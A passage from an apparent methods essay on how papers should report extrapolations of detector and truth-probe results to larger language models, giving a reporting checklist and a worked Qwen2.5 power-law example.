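Many of these papers were not written to make forecasts. A team developing a detector may test it at three model sizes to see whether it fails, and requiring prediction intervals for every such plot would slow useful work. Early, rough trends also give other researchers something to test. Manek's study exists because Chaudhary and colleagues published a claim specific enough to check.

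This is a fair defence of plots without intervals unless the paper draws a conclusion about models that nobody measured. Bhatnagar and colleagues rightly call their conclusion a conjecture in the discussion, but their results section states the same expectation without that label. Tigges and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues kept their conclusions close to what they measured, so a reader loses little from the missing intervals.

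Exploratory papers could also print their scores, which takes almost no effort. Manek's table of 11 AUROCs gives readers enough to calculate an interval, try another curve or add a model, while a scatter plot with a smoothed line does not.

### What a claim about larger models should report

A paper that does make a prediction should give:

- every score with its model size and sampling error, including the models left out of the fit and the reason;
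- the target model's size, whether that counts total or active parameters, and whether it is a base model or an assistant;
- a prediction interval, with a note on what varies in it (seeds, models or families);
- the forecast from at least one other curve that fits about as well;
- the forecast from persistence, and the result of leaving out the largest measured model and predicting it.

A power law fitted to truth-probe errors from seven Qwen2.5 base models (0.5B to 72B, a million labels each) predicts an error of 0.035 for a dense 720B base model of the same family. The 95% prediction interval is 0.023 to 0.054 if the power law holds. A power law with a floor of 0.03 fits about as well and predicts 0.045, a curve that turns predicts 0.054, and persistence, which assumes no further change, predicts 0.056. In the longest held-out test, forecasts from models of up to 3B came within 0.02 of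 the measured error at 32B and 72B in 15 of 22 cases. Nobody has tested the law above 72B, and the interval does not apply to other families.
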